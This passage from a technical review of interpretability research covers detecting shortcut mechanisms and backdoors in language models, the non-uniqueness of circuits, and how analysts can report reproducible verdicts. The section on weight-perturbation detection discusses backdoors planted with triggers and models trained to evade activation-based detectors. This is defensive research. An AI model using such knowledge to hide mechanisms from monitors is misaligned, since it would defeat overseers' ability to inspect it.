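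The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new names of both kinds. One simple detector measures how far a new activation h is from the trusted ones:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. Differences count for less in directions where the trusted activations vary more. If the trusted activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in some direction, a value of 16 there is three standard deviations from the mean.

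Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so these tests include questions where the two contexts call for different methods that reach the same right answer. This detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama on questions where Alice and Bob agree, and 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where they disagree. Detection didn't depend on the answers being different, which is what an investigator would want when looking for right answers reached by shallow methods.

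The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are average scores across the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models. On most other tasks it worked only in Mistral, or in neither. On a few tasks, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, which explains some of its low scores. But it did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than guessing there on average.

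The distance between the two contexts in the model's activations explains most of this pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

separation = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

where μ(Alice) and μ(Bob) are the average activations in the two contexts. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This makes sense for a detector that measures distance from Alice's activations, since it can't flag Bob's if they are in the same place. Llama's contexts were closer together than Mistral's.

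It also raises doubts about what the successful detectors had found. A model could represent Alice and Bob very differently while using the same method for both, or change methods with only a small change in its activations. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, found only a weak relation between the separation in activations and the separation in the model's outputs (R² = 0.09).

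EleutherAI's original experiments used only one name for each character. A simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have reached that score by recognising the name. EleutherAI later used many names, with none appearing in both the trusted set and the test set. Detection became harder on some tasks, which suggests that the earlier scores depended partly on the names.

More elaborate detectors mostly drew the same distinctions as the simple distance. One counted features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted ones, and its scores had a 0.99 correlation with the distance. Detectors that used attribution patching to estimate how attention heads affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. They did worse overall, but sometimes scored above chance where detectors based on activations didn't. They are also closer to detecting a mechanism,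 because they estimate effects on the answer.

EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging and stopped prioritizing this work. The detectors couldn't reliably find a second way of answering that the experimenters had deliberately built into a model.

### Changing the weights slightly

Someone who wants to hide a mechanism can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares inputs by how small changes to the model's weights affect its answers to them. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages one should usually damage the other.

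Their method samples many slightly altered versions of the model. For each version, it measures the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, where a higher loss means that the model gives an answer a lower probability. Nobody has to know the right answer to the new input, because the method uses the answer that the original model gave. Consider three altered versions and their effects on the loss:

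| Altered version | Trusted example | New input A | New input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Input A's loss rises most when the trusted example's loss does, so their correlation is 1. Input B's loss rises least in that case, and its correlation with the trusted example is −1. By default, the method averages each input's correlations with all the trusted examples and treats a low average as a sign of a different mechanism.

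Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should work. A hidden mechanism that left normal performance intact would have to depend on directions in the weights that hardly affect the trusted examples. Changing the weights in those directions would then change the hidden mechanism's answers but barely change the trusted ones, which would lower the correlation.

Most of the tests involved backdoors, which are responses that an attacker trains a model to give when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. On image models, the method averaged a defence rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including in models trained to evade detectors that use activations.

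These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but a backdoor is probably easier to find than a shortcut. Its designer adds it to a model that already works, and the trusted set contains no examples of it. A shortcut may develop alongside the general route and share weights with it. In *Reason to Rote*, for example, a model stored wrong sums partly by adjusting neurons that it also used for addition. A change to those neurons could affect stored and calculated answers together, and the correlation would stay high.

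### Labels, a trusted set or neither

The methods differ in what an investigator has to supply, and in how close their tests come to detecting a shallow route:

| Method | Labels | Trusted set | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier (Zhao and colleagues) | Right and wrong steps | No | Finding wrong steps |
| Graph classifier (Guo and colleagues) | Right and wrong answers | No | Finding wrong answers |
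| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | None | No | Grouping right answers to one task |
| Distance between activations (Johnston and colleagues) | None | Yes | Telling two trained behaviours apart |
| Altered weights (Keenan and colleagues) | None | Yes, a small one | Finding backdoors |

Labels of right and wrong are easy to get, but they don't identify the mechanism that produced an answer. Training a classifier to recognize mechanisms requires answers whose mechanism is already known, and so far these come mainly from models with planted shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues' classifier transferred poorly between tasks, so it would be risky to assume that a classifier trained on such a model would work on a commercial one.

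A trusted set is more realistic. The investigator could fill it with correct answers to questions that the suspected shortcut gets wrong, such as the shortcut-resistant questions about beliefs that You and colleagues wrote. An answer with low similarity to this set would suggest that the model had used the shortcut. The trusted questions would have to match the others in difficulty and wording, or the detector might flag easy questions just for being easy.

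Whichever sorting method the analyst uses, they should run the patching tests on one random sample of the answers it flags and another of the answers it passes. Checking only the flagged answers would show how many are false alarms, but not how many shallow answers the method missed.

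## Whether two analysts reach the same verdict

Two analysts who study the same output can disagree because several explanations fit the evidence equally well, or because they made different reasonable choices, such as how to ablate a component, and got different results. A shared procedure would make their choices the same, but other explanations might still fit the evidence as well as the one they both reached.

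### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible part of the network, or circuit, on its own, and 85 circuits reproduced the full network's output perfectly.

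They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. For XOR, one analyst might describe the steps as "A or B" and "not both", and another as "A without B" and "B without A". Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 across all circuits. This total is less worrying than it seems because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and because XOR has only four basic inputs that could expose a wrong reading.

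In their other approach, which is harder to dismiss, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping values between runs, much like the swap of Texas for California. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so passing every swap test didn't identify the algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as a network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four. This is mildly encouraging for language models, because they learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

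Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But an analyst who wants to know which route produced an answer has to choose between explanations, at least when one contains an intermediate step that the other lacks.

### Circuits with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds one circuit in a language model, then looks for a rival by searching again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both, though two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

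Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but another of their results makes this less clear. Removing the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. The second circuit works in isolation, but it evidently couldn't replace the first inside the model. The few connections the circuits share may be essential, or the other connections left in the model may interfere.

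A chain of three connections also achieved 86.7% accuracy by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Ablating one connection at a time would therefore miss all three, as with the overdetermined answers discussed earlier.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect circuits with little overlap. Suppose every circuit has s components, and each component adds a fixed amount, at most B, to the scores for the possible answers. Divide the range of possible totals into cells of width δ. With N prompts and m scores per prompt, the number of cells is at most

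cells = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^(N·m)

If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same scores. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair must also have few components in common. The argument relies on three assumptions:

- Components' contributions simply add up, with normalisation ignored.
- Each contribution is approximately linear near the original run.
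- The model's chosen answer leads by some margin, and reducing the model to a circuit changes each score by less than half that margin.

Counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model depends on the last assumption. The counting condition can also fail. GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, which allow at most 2^156 circuits. For 100 prompts with two scores each, even the coarsest grid has 2^200 cells, so the argument guarantees nothing at that level of detail. Dividing the model into smaller parts would allow many more circuits.

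The condition is much easier to meet for a single answer, because with one prompt and two scores the exponent N·m falls from 200 to 2. When there is only one output to explain, fewer explanations can be ruled out, so more of them will usually fit.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the experimenter analyzed the answer to each question separately, selecting 12 neurons and measuring how each of their 4,096 subsets affected the logit difference.

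In one test, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. These activations were nearly the same on every question, so swapping them changed very little, while zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on.

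Two analysts could disagree about these neurons because each kind of ablation tests something different. The swap is more informative about how the model chose Paris over Stockholm, and it gave no sign that the neurons carried anything specific to Paris.

The other test used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the bridge entity, which answers the first step, is Simba. The experimenter copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question that asked only for the main character into the two-step question. Across three small models, this made the bridge entity the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the right answer's lead.

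In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The experimenter chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming, but it makes sense because a smaller change can overturn a narrow lead.

Two analysts could therefore report completely different neurons for the same answer, and both could be right that the neurons they found can change it. They could still agree about the route, because either group of neurons changes the answer from Scar to Simba.

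### Thousands of analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices affect the result. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one.

Mahale analysed the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small using many combinations of seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace ablated activations with, how to measure success and how to word the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many components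 it involved.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum is over all statements. If six of ten analyses produce "early" and four produce "late", the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 53%.

| What the analyses have in common | Flip rate |
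|---|---|
| Only the model and task | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The method of ablation | 70.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with a statement about layers only | 27.1% |

The analyses disagreed about which layers mattered most. Early layers ranked as most important in 47.9% of them and late layers in 43.6%. Fixing any one analytical choice, even the most influential, still left most pairs of analyses in disagreement.

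The 27.1% figure averages over circuit sizes with very different disagreement rates. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or more connections, made up over a third of the total and always led to the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

The circuits contain real information. With size held fixed, statements that included a size class flipped 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. This advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. Above that size, random circuits agreed at least as often, because a large random sample spreads across the whole model and nearly always leads to the same statement.

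Mahale studied one model and one task, and cautions that the result may not hold at a larger scale. The grid also weights every combination equally, although experts would prefer some to others, and one of the four measures of success accounted for 52% of the analyses that produced a circuit. So 73.2% isn't the probability that two experienced analysts would disagree, but the study does show that choosing a published method isn't enough to make a result reproducible.

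### One mechanism in different dress?

Different circuits may only be different descriptions of the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded about how Pythia models copy rare and common tokens. If so, much of this disagreement would be harmless.

Their strongest evidence comes from testing connections on other frequency groups and swapping activations between groups. Connections found only in one frequency group's circuit improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In all but the smallest model, swapping activations between groups carried over the intended answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as swapping within a group. By contrast, in the small transformers with two known rules, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

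Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. Pairs of circuits in the GPT-2 study agreed on 60.3% of examples, but about 59.7% would be expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa expresses the difference on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

This counts against treating the circuits as equivalent, but it is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were barely better than guessing, so many of their right answers were probably due to chance. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, but these were right about 95% of the time, which left few errors to compare. Those errors may also have come from the ablation rather than the mechanism.

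Agreement on individual examples is also weak evidence that two circuits are related. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in all but the smallest models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that are each 88% accurate would agree on 79% of examples, and two that are each 96% accurate would agree on 92%. By Mahale's standard, these circuits might look unrelated too.

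The transfer and swap results are better evidence, but Mahale's comparison doesn't include those tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method fixed and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the method. Both conclusions could be right, because a good method may return many versions of one mechanism, and a wide range of settings also returns circuits that hardly work. Running the transfer and swap tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would help settle the question.

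### What carries over to one answer

Chen et al., Mahale et al. and Bayat Makou et al. studied circuits for whole tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead extracted a circuit for each individual prompt, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts each time, then included a part in the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task's prompts.

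They then asked whether the circuits were consistent within a task and specific to it. These are the results when they scored the parts with integrated gradients:

| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

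Circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific. Ablating the circuit for addition, for example, would typically damage an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but varied widely between examples.

An analyst who finds a particular MLP layer in the circuit for the Dallas prompt learns little about the route the model took, since the same layer would probably appear for an unrelated prompt. Individual neurons are more informative, but they may not recur on a similar question. If they don't, the analyst can't tell whether the model used a different mechanism or the scores were noisy.

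The scoring method also made a large difference, and in one comparison it changed the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani found that integrated gradients and relevance patching produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an overlap of 0.56.

Nobody can convert Mahale's flip rates into an error rate for a single answer. Analysts might disagree less about a single prompt, because a circuit for a whole task can mix several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues reduce this mixing by grouping examples with similar computation before looking for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. Analysts might also disagree more about a single prompt, because its scores are noisier and rule out fewer explanations.

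Analysts can disagree about which neurons or layers were involved and still agree on the verdict, for example that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. None of these studies measured how often analysts disagree about whether a route was shallow or general.

### Reporting a verdict that others can check

The analyst should write down in advance the predictions, the settings, and the rule for turning the results into a verdict. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, which makes it harder to present an unwelcome result as a surprise.

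The analyst should then repeat the analysis with other settings that a competent colleague might have chosen. Mahale proposes reporting what share of the settings supports the most common claim, and accepting the claim only if that share reaches a level fixed in advance. The lowest level in the study was 80%, and the most common claim about GPT-2 reached 41.1%. The report should also include settings that produced no result, since leaving them out can make agreement look stronger.

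For tests on groups of neurons, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* recommends using other comparisons besides random neurons. The analyst should also try activations from similar questions, report how small a subset can change the answer, and state how far the answer originally led the alternatives.

Agreement across settings doesn't prove a verdict is right. Two analysts who use the same cross-layer transcoder could both miss the same intermediate step. Analysts should therefore include settings that use tools with different weaknesses, and report the rival verdict and the results that support it.

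Suppose an analyst tries 12 combinations of settings on the Dallas prompt. Nine support the two-step route, and three, all with cross-layer transcoders, show only a direct path. The two-step verdict has 75% support, but two combinations picked at random would disagree 41% of the time. The report should give both counts, state that the three dissenting combinations point to a stored completion, and explain that cross-layer transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps. A reader who doesn't accept that explanation can then see how much of the verdict depends on it.
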